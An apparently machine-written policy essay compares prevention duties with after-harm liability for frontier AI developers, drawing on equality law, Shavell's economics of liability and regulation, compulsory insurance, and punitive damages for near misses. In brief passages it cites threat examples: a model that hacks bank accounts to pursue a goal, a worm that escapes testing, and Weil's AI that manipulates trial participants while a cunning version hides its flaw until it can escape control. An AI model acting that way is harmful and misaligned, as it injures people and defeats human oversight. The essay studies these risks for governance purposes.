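# Do duties to prevent harm work better than liability after harm for AI developers?

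## The two approaches and what it means for one to work better

The law can make a company careful in two ways. After-the-fact liability leaves the company to its own judgment but obliges it to pay, or to change its conduct, if someone is harmed and brings a claim. A prevention duty requires the company to look for dangers and reduce them beforehand, with a penalty for failing to do so even if nobody is harmed. Equality lawyers usually call this a positive duty.

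Legislators now have to choose between these approaches, or combine them, for frontier developers, the handful of companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta) that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws written for these companies are too new to provide much evidence of which approach works better. Equality law has a longer record, because governments have used both approaches there for decades. The employers and public bodies it covers differ from AI companies in many respects, but like them, they know far more about their own conduct than the people they might hurt do.

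### A harassed worker under each approach

Suppose a manager in an Australian firm sexually harasses an employee. Until 2022, federal sex discrimination law mainly gave her a right to complain. She had to take her case to the Australian Human Rights Commission, the national equality body, and try to resolve it there. If that failed, she had to go to court and risk having to pay legal costs. The employer didn't have to show what it had done to prevent harassment until the case reached court. The Commission's *Respect@Work* (2020) concluded that the system was "no longer fit for purpose".

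This is complaint-based enforcement, and it depends on people who mostly do not complain. In 2022, 18% of workers who were sexually harassed made a formal report or complaint, according to *People who made a report or complaint about sexual harassment*, from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW). In *Abandoning individual enforcement*, a study of age discrimination law in Britain, Australia and Sweden, Blackham (2023) observes that the people whom discrimination affects most are probably the least able to enforce their rights. The public rarely hears about the claims people do make because, as the legal scholar Allen notes in a submission on the Australian system, the vast majority settle or lapse in a confidential process.

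In November 2022, Australia's Parliament changed the law to require employers to act before anyone complains. According to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Guidelines for Complying with the Positive Duty under the Sex Discrimination Act*, employers must now take "reasonable and proportionate measures" to eliminate harassment, sex discrimination and related conduct as far as possible. Since December 2023 the Commission has been able to enforce that duty without waiting for a complaint. Workers can still bring their own claims.

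### Why the "duty of care" is something else

Negligence, the branch of law under which people sue over injuries caused by carelessness, already includes a "duty of care", which sounds like a duty to prevent harm. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that American law requires everyone, including AI developers, to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. According to Fathom, an AI policy group, courts decide what is reasonable by weighing how likely and severe the harm was and how burdensome further precautions would have been. A developer that releases a dangerous model without testing it may well breach its duty of care on release, but normally nobody can take legal action over the breach until it causes harm.

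A negligence claim requires actual harm, as well as a duty, a breach of that duty, and a causal link between the breach and the harm. A speeding driver who hits nobody, for example, owes no damages. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry, 2022) describes the case of Michael Buckley, a pipe fitter whose railway employer negligently exposed him to asbestos for three years. He could have recovered compensation if he had developed cancer, but he had no symptoms, and in 1997 the US Supreme Court rejected his claims for emotional distress and the cost of medical monitoring. On Adar and Perry's reading of the doctrine, he also could not have obtained an order to stop the exposure while it was happening. An Oregon smoker who sued over her raised risk of lung cancer also lost for lack of actual harm.

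English law is much the same. According to the Global Health and Human Rights Database, the House of Lords held in *Rothwell*, a 2007 case about workers with symptomless lung changes from asbestos, that neither the risk of future illness nor anxiety about it counts as damage. One of the judges, Lord Scott, said the victim of negligence "must await events". AI does not seem to change this. In 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, saw no obstacle in principle to negligence claims over AI. *AI liability*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, lists loss among the things a claimant would have to prove.

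As a narrow exception, courts can sometimes grant an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, before a wrong has happened. English judges now call these orders precautionary injunctions. *"Newcomer" Injunctions* (Capper, 2025) finds no formula for granting them; courts have mainly considered how likely the wrong is and how much damage it would do. *Comparative notes on injunction and wrongful risk-taking* (van Boom, 2010) describes a case in which a brickworks had dug away the ground supporting its neighbour's land. The court refused to order preventive works because they would have cost up to £35,000 to avert damage of at most £1,600. By contrast, a French court ordered the operator of a badly designed golf course to rebuild a fairway, a bunker and a hole. But van Boom found little practical experience with such orders against careless risk-taking, and in England the dominant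 view is still that negligence involves no free-standing duty of care. Someone relying on a statutory duty is in a better position, and may obtain an injunction if the legislature designed the duty to protect people like them.

Van Boom also retells the Roman story of Lucius Veratius, a rich man who enjoyed hitting strangers in the street and had a slave follow him with a purse to pay each victim the fixed legal penalty on the spot. Van Boom argues that if courts award money but will not order the conduct to stop, the law of civil wrongs becomes a tax on bad behaviour. Adar and Perry would go further than injunctions and abolish the harm requirement, so that anyone exposed to an unreasonable risk could sue at once. Negligence would then be close to a prevention duty enforced by private lawsuits.

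That proposal is useful even to people who dislike it, because it isolates the important difference between the two approaches. Both can demand exactly the same care, but they differ in whether the company or the victim has to act first, and in whether anyone has the power to enforce before harm occurs. Liability can also work before harm occurs, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them. Economic theory addresses when that reason is strong enough.

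### The parts of a prevention duty

The term "prevention duty" covers laws with very little in common. Five things define each duty: who holds it, what standard it sets, what the holder must record, who can check compliance, and what happens on a breach. *Making Europe More Equal* (Crowley, 2016), a study for Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, describes dozens of duties in enough detail to compare them. Four of them, as they stood in 2016, illustrate the range.

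| Duty | Holder | Standard | Record | Who checks | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | Employers in all sectors | Take effective measures against discrimination | None, beyond displaying the Act at work | Commission for Protection against Discrimination | Prosecution under the Act |
| Ireland | Public authorities | Have regard to equality and human rights | Issues and actions in plans, progress in reports | Human Rights and Equality Commission | An invitation to carry out a review and prepare a plan |
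| Lithuania (general equality law) | State and municipal bodies | Ensure equal rights in all legislation and run programmes | Measures in strategic plans | Equal Opportunities Ombudsman | Administrative fine |
| Portugal | Municipalities | Bring gender equality into all their work | A municipal equality plan | Commission for Citizenship and Gender Equality | None |

The standard a duty sets probably deserves the closest reading. Some duties, like Ireland's, require a body only to consider a goal. Australia's harassment duty requires reasonable steps, and a few duties, like Lithuania's, are drafted as obligations to reach a result. A body can comply with a duty to consider by thinking about a problem and then doing nothing. That is roughly why *Delivering Equality* (Spencer and Fredman, 2006) proposed replacing the British duties of the time with one that requires public bodies to act but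 gives them more freedom over how.

However, a demanding standard can achieve little. Crowley reports that when the Lithuanian ombudsman surveyed public authorities, they had responded poorly to the duty, and many did not know how to build it into their plans, even though the law provided for fines. In Hungary, a 2011 study by the equality authority found that employers saw no value in the equality plans they had to draw up, and that finishing a plan did not guarantee any action. This is box-ticking, which means producing the documents a duty calls for without changing the conduct it aims at. A related weakness is the enforcement gap, the difference between what a duty requires and what anyone has the power, money or information to enforce. Portugal's duty has this gap by design, because it provides for a plan and a monitor but no sanction.

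Crowley sorts equality duties into three types. Preventive duties require public and private organisations to take measures against discrimination and harassment. Institutional duties also apply to both sectors but are more ambitious, requiring organisations to build systems that promote equality for their staff or the people who use their services. Mainstreaming duties apply only to public authorities, which must have due regard to equality when they legislate, budget and make policy.

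The typology matters when applying this evidence to AI. A law that requires a private company to guard against specified dangers from its products is closest to a preventive duty, but several of the evaluations Crowley collects concern mainstreaming duties on public bodies, which have no competitors and seldom go bankrupt. The general preventive duties in the study were also the vaguest, and hardly indicated which measures an organisation should take. Crowley finds that reports of positive effects come most often from countries whose legislation sets out the duty in detail. This pattern is plausible, but the study relies heavily on a survey of 21 equality bodies, which help to run the duties and often campaigned for them.

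### What would count as working better

The most important measure of success is how much harm an approach prevents, both in how many people are hurt and in how badly. Three other measures can conflict with it.

One way to compare the two approaches is by their costs, which fall on different people. A complaint system spends money only where something has gone wrong, but much of the expense and strain falls on the victim. A prevention duty relieves individuals of that burden, a benefit the legal scholar Sandra Fredman puts first in her case for proactive measures. But it also creates work for every organisation it covers, including those that were already careful, and someone has to fund the regulator.

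Liability is clearly better at compensating victims, since a fine for breaching a prevention duty normally goes to the state. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues, as one of its central points, that AI policy is dominated by rules that apply before harm and gives too little attention to who pays afterwards and whether redress comes in time. The paper also argues that some harms from AI emerge only once people use a system in the real world, so even a sophisticated list of risks drawn up in advance will miss them. This seems right, and it is a reason to keep liability alongside a prevention duty. It is a weaker reason to drop the duty, because the list may still include many harms that nobody could adequately compensate.

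The last measure is how much useful information each approach produces. Lawsuits can make a company's internal documents public, but confidential settlements keep them secret. Even a full trial may produce little that other companies can use. Fathom imagines a juror deciding whether an AI company's choice of tests was reasonable ten years earlier, when the field has since changed so much that the verdict offers little guidance. A duty to record and report can produce information every year, though its quality depends on what the duty holder must record and who reads it.

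### Why the comparison is hard

Counting complaints before and after a prevention duty takes effect can make a duty that works look like a failure. Suppose 1,000 workers are harassed and 18% of them complain, making 180 complaints. If a new duty cuts the number of harassed workers to 800, and better procedures persuade 30% of them to complain, complaints rise by a third, to 240, while harassment falls by a fifth. In Australia's official statistics, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare treats a higher reporting rate as progress because it suggests greater trust in workplaces. The rate barely changed between 2018, when it was 17%, and 2022. Reporting is rarer still on American campuses. The US National Academies estimate that about 2 to 7% of harassed people file a report with their institution, and advise measuring prevalence with large surveys instead.

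Surveys measure harm better than counts of complaints do, if someone funds them repeatedly. Rosenfeld's *The Surprising Decline of Workplace Sexual Harassment Incidence* used three decades of US government surveys to show that the share of women in the federal workforce who had experienced harassment in the previous two years fell by more than half between 1987 and 2016. Counts of complaints could not have established this. But the surveys don't show what caused the fall, because the law, the workforce and public attitudes all changed over the same period. Crowley found few evaluations of equality duties, and their results were mixed. They tended to show changes in how organisations consult and make decisions more clearly than changes in people's lives.

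The two approaches are also hard to compare because they rarely operate separately. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe three ways to influence an AI developer: rules that mandate safety practices, penalties for breaking the rules, and damages if harm follows. Each affects the others. Courts treat breaking a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, so a new duty makes lawsuits easier to win, and the prospect of lawsuits makes the duty more expensive to ignore. If a company becomes more careful when several of these apply, it is hard to tell which one caused the change. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over liability if forced to, but they would rather have both.

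The measurement problem is worse for frontier developers because the harms that most worry regulators are severe and rare. The same article gives three examples. In the first, a company testing its model prompts it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. In the second, a user gives a model an innocent goal, such as making money, and the model pursues it by breaking into bank accounts. In the third, a criminal uses a model released without proper safeguards to build a worm they could not have built alone. The article also discusses catastrophes that kill thousands of people, where the damages could exceed everything the company owns. Such a company is judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay the full award, so the threat of liability deters it too little.

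Events like these are too rare to show a trend over a few years. A decade without a catastrophe would be consistent with an excellent law, but also with a useless law and good luck. Evidence about frontier developers therefore has to come largely from smaller incidents and from intermediate signs, such as whether a company tests its models more thoroughly or delays a release. Companies can fairly easily produce some of these signs, such as published test results, for show.

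## When economic theory favours liability and when it favours duties

AI catastrophes are too rare for their frequency to be measured, so the choice between liability and prevention duties rests partly on economic theory. The standard analysis is *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) by Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard. It compares the two as ways of getting people and companies to take the right amount of care, which economists define as the amount that minimises the cost of precautions plus the expected cost of accidents. Shavell found that the better approach depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

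### The four determinants

Liability works better when a company understands its risks better than a public authority does, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the company. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives the example of someone chopping down a backyard tree. No authority could know the chance that the tree will hit the neighbour's garage. Regulation works better when everyone can see the danger, as with speeding past a school, or when judging the danger takes specialist knowledge that companies may lack, such as epidemiology.

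Liability gives people less reason to prevent harm when they couldn't pay for all of it. Hotel fires, explosions and collapsing dams can easily cause losses greater than the owner's wealth. Liability also gives people less reason to take care when they might escape a lawsuit. Victims may be unable to trace a harm to its source, may discover it only decades later, or may each lose too little to make suing worthwhile. For instance, someone whose bank account is emptied by malware may never learn which AI model was used in writing it.

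Administrative cost favours liability because liability costs money only once something has gone wrong. Shavell (2012) showed in a simple model that this gives negligence a built-in cost advantage over regulation. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, concludes that lawsuits are the more effective tool for very unlikely events. That advice is sensible for minor accidents but less so for catastrophes, where inspection costs little compared with the harm at stake.

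Shavell thought the law already roughly followed these factors, though no one had planned it. Courts deal with everyday accidents, while regulators also constrain serious hazards to health and the environment. Frontier AI doesn't fit neatly into either group. Developers know more about their models than any regulator does, which favours liability. But the worst harms could exceed developers' assets and may be hard to trace, which favours duties.

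### Why a company may skip a worthwhile precaution

Suppose a precaution costs c and lowers the probability of an accident from p₀ to p₁, and the accident would cause harm H. Society gains from the precaution if

(p₀ − p₁) × H > c

A company that faces only the threat of liability makes a different calculation. It can lose no more than its assets, A, and it expects a court to hold it liable only with probability q. It will take the precaution if

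(p₀ − p₁) × q × min(H, A) > c

where min(H, A) means whichever is smaller, the harm or the company's assets. This is a yes-or-no version of Shavell's 1983 model, in which a company chooses how much to spend on care. He proved that unless a lawsuit is certain and the company can pay in full, it spends too little.

An imaginary developer with $30 billion in assets is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. Spending $200 million on testing and safeguards would cut that chance to 0.5%. If the harm occurs, the developer has a 50% chance of being held liable.

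| | Society | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in probability | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Loss if the accident happens | $100 billion | $30 billion, with a 50% chance of having to pay |
| Expected saving | $500 million | $75 million |
| Cost of the precaution | $200 million | $200 million |
| Net result | Gains $300 million | Loses $125 million |

The developer therefore does not run the programme, although it would be an excellent investment for society. The developer's limited assets weaken its incentive more than its chance of escaping liability does. If it could pay for the whole harm, the programme would save it $250 million even at q = 0.5, so it would run the programme. If liability were certain but its assets were still $30 billion, the programme would save it only $150 million, so it still would not run it.

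Liability deters too little when a party could cause more harm than it can pay for, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000, who treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability like one that creates $30,000. Shavell also considers an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident causing billions of dollars in harm would cost the company only $100 million, so it may build a plant that it should not build and then spend too little on safety.

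Investors value the largest AI developers at far more than $30 billion, and the developer in the example would act once it could pay more than $80 billion. But market value is a poor guide to what victims could collect after a catastrophe, because much of it depends on future sales that the catastrophe would put in doubt.

The second formula describes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Shavell showed that negligence creates a stronger incentive, because a company that takes enough care escapes liability. If courts regard the $200 million programme as part of reasonable care, it saves the developer its entire expected liability of $150 million (1% × 0.5 × $30 billion). This is twice the saving under strict liability but still less than the programme costs.

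In practice the advantage is often smaller. A victim normally has to prove that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm. The developer is then liable only for accidents that the programme would have stopped, and its saving falls back towards $75 million. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that courts also tend to ask narrow questions about care. If an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to ask AI developers whether they used well-established safety methods, but not whether they should have built that kind of model.

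### How large a penalty has to be

A prevention duty can make the developer act before any accident, but only if breaking the duty costs more than obeying it. Liability already makes the programme worth $75 million to the developer, so the expected penalty has to exceed the remaining $125 million of its cost. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that the regulator discovers the breach and imposes the fine. If the regulator fines one breach in four, the fine has to be more than $500 million, and if it fines one in ten, more than $1.25 billion. Without liability, those figures rise to $800 million and $2 billion.

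These fines are very large, but a company with $30 billion can pay them. The main economic advantage of a duty over liability for catastrophic risks is that the regulator can collect fines before a disaster, while the company is still solvent, and can penalise careless conduct, which is much more common than disaster.

The law also has to penalise developers for skipping the precaution that matters. Suppose it fines the developer only for failing to publish a safety plan, which costs $1 million to write. The developer will write the plan and still skip the $200 million programme. Neither a larger fine nor better enforcement would prevent this box-ticking, because the developer is complying with the duty as legislators defined it.

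Even a well-drafted duty would let the developer release models that are too dangerous to be worth releasing. Shavell makes this criticism of safety regulation in general, because companies that follow the rules do not have to pay for the remaining harm. After the programme, the imaginary model still has a 0.5% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, an expected loss of $500 million. With the cost of the programme included, the expected cost to society is $700 million, but the developer expects to pay only $275 million. It would therefore release a model worth $400 million to it and nothing to anyone else. A duty could in principle forbid such a release, but the regulator would then have to judge the model's benefits as well as its dangers.

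### When the regulator sets the wrong standard

In Shavell's 1983 model, unlike in the example so far, the regulator doesn't know which precaution to require. Each company knows how much harm it could cause, but the regulator knows only how that harm is distributed across companies, so it has to impose the same standard on all of them. Its best option is the standard that would suit a company of average risk. Safer companies then spend too much on precautions and more dangerous ones spend too little.

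Suppose a second AI developer has a weaker model, with a 0.1% chance of causing the same $100 billion of harm, and the law requires it to run the same $200 million programme. If the programme halves the risk again, society spends $200 million to reduce expected harm by $50 million. Strong enforcement makes this mistake more expensive, because a developer facing only a small fine might sensibly have ignored the rule.

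A regulator may also require the wrong precaution. Weil considers this likely for AI because experts disagree so much about the risks. Legislators must agree on a level of risk before they can write a rule, and he expects the result to be too lax or too strict. Companies that meet the rule then have little reason to do more. Liability requires no such agreement in advance, and it gives companies a reason to address dangers that no regulator has thought of.

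Weil's argument is convincing for harms that happen often enough to produce lawsuits. If a company underestimates how often its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, for example, it will learn of its mistake from the claims. But a company that underestimates the risk of a catastrophe may not find out until the catastrophe happens. Suppose the developer in the main example believes that its model has a 0.01% chance of causing disaster, when the true figure is 1%. Halving the risk then appears to the developer to be worth only $5 million, even if it could pay for all the harm and was certain to be sued. Shavell extends his model to this situation and finds that regulation does better than liability when the regulator knows that the danger is much greater than companies think.

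It is hard to say whether an AI regulator would know this. It would only need to be less optimistic about a model than the developer is, even if it didn't understand the model better, and a developer racing its competitors has reasons to be optimistic. The regulator would also have only a handful of frontier developers to supervise, so it could examine each one instead of setting one standard for the average company.

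A duty can also draw on the company's knowledge by requiring it to identify its own risks and justify its precautions. This avoids a fixed list of safety measures that soon goes out of date. However, the regulator then has to judge whether the company's justification is sound, which requires much of the expertise it lacks.

### Using liability and duties together

Economists used to treat safety regulation and liability mainly as substitutes. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) argued that the two work better together under uncertainty, because negligence liability alone then leads to the wrong level of precaution, which regulation can correct. They also found that the regulator should set a lower standard when both are in force than it would without liability. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later showed that the proof needs one more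 assumption, which they call mild.

Shavell had reached a similar result by a different route, and his numerical example shows why it holds. In the example, each party could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. A regulator relying on a safety standard alone would do best to require everyone to spend $86.12 on care. Shavell then adds liability and varies the parties' assets and the chance that victims sue.

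| Assets | Chance of suit | Better if used alone | Best standard when used together | Parties that spend more than the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 | Those that could cause more than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 | Those that could cause more than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | None |

When parties' assets and the chance of suit are highest, the regulator can set a low standard, because the threat of liability makes the more dangerous parties spend more on precautions than the standard requires. The low standard spares the safer parties needless expense. As assets and the chance of suit fall, fewer parties exceed the standard, so the regulator has to raise it. In the last case, liability changes nobody's behaviour, and precautions depend entirely on regulation.

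A frontier developer that could cause a catastrophe resembles the last case. The most dangerous parties in that case expect to pay 30 cents for every dollar of harm they cause, while the developer in the worked example expects to pay 15 cents. The comparison is loose because the result also depends on how quickly spending reduces risk. Still, it suggests that the argument for a lenient standard applies to ordinary harms, which developers can pay for, but not to catastrophic ones. A sensible law would probably require a lot from developers on catastrophic risks and rely more on the courts for other harms.

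Liability also remains useful when accidents kill people, because no payment can fully compensate the victims. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* examines cases where compensation is only partial and potential victims can change their exposure to the danger. Negligence liability alone is again inefficient in these cases, and the best policy may combine it with regulation.

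If duties and liability operate together, legislators have to decide whether a company that followed the rules can still be sued. Shavell's model implies that the company should still be open to suit, because the regulatory standard is only a minimum. The law already works roughly this way. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci observe in *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges* that courts generally demand more care than regulators do when both are involved.

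Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, are more sympathetic to companies. Courts make mistakes, and the risk of a wrong ruling discourages companies from entering a market or developing useful products. If a regulator gathers information in advance and bases its standards on it, compliance should sometimes protect a company from lawsuits completely and sometimes only reduce the damages it pays. For frontier AI, complete protection would be hard to justify while regulators know so much less than developers, because it would remove a developer's financial reason to act on dangers the rules don't cover.

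### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil accepts that ordinary liability cannot deter a company from risking a catastrophe it could never pay for. His essay *Your AI Breaks It?* proposes making the company pay for that risk before a catastrophe happens. Courts would hold frontier developers strictly liable, as they do people who keep tigers or blast with dynamite. If an AI system caused a modest harm that could easily have been catastrophic, the court would also award punitive damages, a payment beyond the victim's own loss, to reflect the uninsurable risk the developer took.

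Weil imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a drug with serious side effects. It struggles to recruit participants honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some are badly hurt. They can sue for their injuries. But the incident also reveals that the developer released a system that would deceive and coerce people against its users' wishes. A system with the same flaw that was better at hiding it might have behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control.

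The proposal depends on how often such near misses occur. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount. With only ten, punitive damages probably could not deter the most extreme risks. As a formula, the condition is N × q × A ≥ H, where N is the number of near misses per catastrophe.

With assets of $30 billion and an even chance of liability, seven near misses per catastrophe would be enough for the $100 billion harm in the worked example, which is a fairly easy condition to meet. The condition would be much harder to meet for a catastrophe that killed a million people. If each life is valued at $10 million, the harm is $10 trillion, which would require 667 near misses per catastrophe, and human extinction would require far more.

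Even when near misses are frequent, punitive damages reduce the risk of catastrophe only if the precautions that prevent near misses also prevent catastrophes. A developer facing punitive damages has a strong reason to eliminate the failures that lead to lawsuits, but it may do so without fixing the underlying flaw. In Weil's own contrast between the clumsy system and the cunning one, the cunning system is more dangerous yet produces fewer warnings. He concedes that if near misses turn out to be unlikely, governments may need a backstop, such as requiring official approval before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for drugs.

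Under the proposal, courts would also have to put a price on a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil wants technical researchers to develop methods for estimating these risks. If they succeed, a regulator could use the same methods to decide what precautions to require, which would remove part of his case against regulation. If they fail, the awards will be close to guesswork, and developers cannot respond sensibly to penalties they cannot predict. Even so, punitive damages for near misses would usefully supplement a prevention duty, because they would reward developers for noticing and fixing warning signs that the regulator had overlooked.

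### Compulsory insurance

Governments could instead require developers to carry enough insurance to pay for the harm they might cause. In the worked example, the developer would have to buy $100 billion of cover. If the insurer can see whether the developer has run the safety programme, it will charge less when it has. Before the insurer's overheads and profit, the premium would be $500 million without the programme (1% × 0.5 × $100 billion) and $250 million with it. The developer would run the programme because spending $200 million on it would save $250 million in premiums.

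If the insurer cannot observe the developer's precautions, it has to charge the same premium with or without the programme, so the programme saves the developer nothing. The developer also no longer risks its own $30 billion, so it loses even the $75 million incentive it had without insurance. Shavell proved in 1986 that compulsory full cover produces the right amount of care when insurers can observe care, and none when they cannot. He thought insurers could easily verify that a company had installed a safety device, but might struggle to tell how well an electricity company had trained its nuclear plant operators.

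Much of an AI developer's safety depends more on its staff's judgement than on its equipment. An insurer could confirm that a company had bought security software or commissioned an outside test, but would find it harder to judge whether the company's researchers took a worrying test result seriously or explained it away.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that requiring companies to hold a minimum level of assets may keep those with fewer assets out of the market, even when their work is worth the risk. In frontier AI, this could protect the largest developers from new competitors.

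*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm in practice. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the answer, although it did not fund the research. He accepts that insurance weakens a company's incentive to take care, a problem economists call moral hazard, so insurers reduce harm overall only if their efforts to control risk outweigh that effect. They can inspect their customers, charge careful ones less, refuse to cover reckless ones, leave part of each loss uninsured and pay for safety research. But insurers have underpriced risks to win business, and some have encouraged customers to comply only superficially or hide information.

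Trout argues that insurance has the most potential to reduce harm where other incentives to prevent it are weakest. He sees less potential in small accidents, and in accidents that injure a company's own customers, who can punish a careless company by going elsewhere, than in catastrophes that harm outsiders. He thinks the other incentives are weak in frontier AI because developers are racing for market share, tend to be overconfident, and do safety research that also benefits their competitors.

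Trout does not expect ordinary insurers to fulfil this potential on their own. He recommends a law requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophic risks, which normal policies usually exclude. A single specialised insurer would provide the cover, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. Having one insurer would prevent a price war in which insurers competed by scrutinising developers less. The law would also forbid a developer from using a pure captive, an insurer that it owns and that covers only its risks, because the developer would then still bear the losses.

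Compulsory insurance relies on duties as well as the courts. Before anyone was harmed, the government would have to require developers to insure, decide how much cover was enough, and check that they had bought it. Insurers would then do much of a regulator's work, with the advantage that they would lose their own money if they judged the risk badly. That advantage is limited because an insurer can lose no more than its capital. An insurer with $50 billion in capital would lose the same amount whether a catastrophe cost $100 billion or $1 trillion.

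## Employers required to review their own workforces in the United States and Northern Ireland

The most direct comparison between prevention duties and liability comes from the United States, which used both against discrimination at work, often on the same employers, for nearly sixty years. From 1965 until 2025, companies that sold to the federal government had to examine their own workforces and plan improvements, and officials could inspect them without waiting for a complaint. Workers could also sue almost any employer that discriminated against them, whether or not it had government contracts.

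### Contractors' plans and workers' lawsuits

The right to sue came out of a political compromise. According to Farhang (2009), in *The Political Development of Job Discrimination Litigation, 1963–1976*, liberal campaigners wanted a federal agency to enforce the ban on job discrimination, with no private lawsuits. Conservative Republicans with decisive votes in the Senate defeated that plan and provided for private lawsuits instead. Under the resulting law, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a worker first complains to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which tries to settle the dispute. The worker may then go to court. According to Hirsh, in *Settling for Less?*, workers file more than 60,000 charges of sex or race discrimination a year, and fewer than one in five ends in the worker's favour.

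Leonard (1990) traces the prevention duty to a 1961 order by President John F. Kennedy, the first to require federal contractors to take "affirmative action" or risk losing their contracts. President Lyndon Johnson's Executive Order 11246 gave the duty its lasting form in 1965, and a 1967 amendment extended it to women.

*The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017) describes how the Order worked. A firm with at least 50 employees and a contract worth $50,000 had to write a plan for each of its workplaces and update it every year. In the plan, the firm compared the share of women and minorities in each type of job with their share among the qualified people it could reasonably recruit. Where it employed too few, it had to set goals and a timetable and make a "good faith" effort to meet them. It also had to keep records of everyone who applied and everyone it hired,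 promoted or dismissed.

The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP), a Labor Department agency, enforced the Order through compliance reviews. Its officers read a company's plan and personnel data, and visited the workplace if they suspected a violation. They could then negotiate an agreement to change the company's practices, sometimes with back pay. In 2004 the agency collected $34.5 million for more than 9,000 workers. The harshest sanction was debarment, which shuts a company out of federal contracts, but the agency rarely used it. By 2001 it had debarred 43 companies, out of more than 500,000 that had held contracts since 1972. About half of the 43 had refused to write a plan or hand over their data.

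### Reviews compared with lawsuits

The sociologists Kalev and Dobbin (2006), in *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces*, compared how management changed after compliance reviews and after lawsuits. In 2002 they surveyed human resources managers about the history of their workplaces, then matched the answers to the annual reports on race and sex that larger employers file with the EEOC. The data covered 814 workplaces between 1971 and 2002, with a median of 23 years for each. About a third had gone through a review, and two-thirds had faced at least one discrimination lawsuit.

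Kalev and Dobbin compared each workplace with itself before and after a review or lawsuit, and controlled for changes that affected all workplaces in the same year. They also controlled for many other influences, including the size of the workplace, its personnel policies and the local supply of workers. Their model included both reviews and lawsuits, so the estimate for each holds the other constant.

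The table below converts their estimates into percentage changes in the odds that a manager belongs to each group. The odds are the number of managers in the group divided by the number outside it. "None" means the effect was not statistically significant.

| First event | Effect measured in | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review, 1971–80 | 1971–80 | +29% | +11% (weak evidence) | +25% |
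| | 1981–92 | +33% | +19% | +26% |
| | 1993–2002 | +37% | +30% | +24% |
| Review, 1981–92 | 1981–92 | +13% | None | +6% |
| | 1993–2002 | None | None | None |
| Review, 1993–2002 | 1993–2002 | None | None | None |
| Lawsuit, 1971–80 | All three periods | None | None | None |
| Lawsuit, 1981–92 | 1981–92 | +14% | None | None |
| | 1993–2002 | +6% | −7% | −11% |
| Lawsuit, 1993–2002 | 1993–2002 | None | None | −5% |

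Early reviews had large effects that lasted for decades. In a workplace where white women held 15% of management jobs, the median in the sample, a first review in the 1970s raised their share to about 19%. That gain of about four percentage points is large compared with the 11-point rise in white women's average share of management over the whole period.

The table understates the effect of lawsuits because it covers only the first one. Every lawsuit, including the first, also raised the odds for all three groups by about 2%, and the typical sued employer faced six lawsuits. For an employer first sued in the 1980s, these effects together raised the odds by the 1990s by about 18% for white women, 7% for Black women and 3% for Black men. Lawsuits therefore changed who became a manager, but several of them together had less effect than one thorough review.

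Kalev and Dobbin explain the difference by arguing that reviewers in the 1970s pressed employers to change how they recruited and promoted people, and the new routines stayed in place after the reviewers left. A lawsuit, they argue, makes discrimination expensive only for a while. Research they cite on employers that faced repeated suits found that managers often defended their practices, treated the case as an anomaly and concentrated on winning it. By the 1980s most discrimination suits were about dismissals, which may have made some employers wary of hiring people who could later sue.

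Complaints also depend on who is willing to file them. Fewer than 1% of African Americans who felt that an employer had discriminated against them filed a charge with the EEOC, according to a study that Kalev and Dobbin cite. They suggest that white women may have gained more from lawsuits because they were increasingly likely to bring charges.

However, the comparison is less fair to lawsuits than it looks. Liability is supposed to work mainly by deterring employers that have not yet been sued. If fear of lawsuits made all employers more careful in a given year, the improvement would appear in the model as an effect of the year, not of the law. Reviews may also have made contractors that had not yet been reviewed more careful, but Title VII covered far more employers. Kalev and Dobbin compared the effects of being inspected and being sued, which is narrower than comparing the effects of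 a duty and liability.

Some evidence supports this wider effect. Kalev and Dobbin describe one study in which Black employment grew faster between 1966 and 1978 in industries and states with more class actions. In another, supermarkets promoted more women, but not more African Americans, into management after a competitor faced a lawsuit. Neither study allows a direct comparison with the wider effect of reviews.

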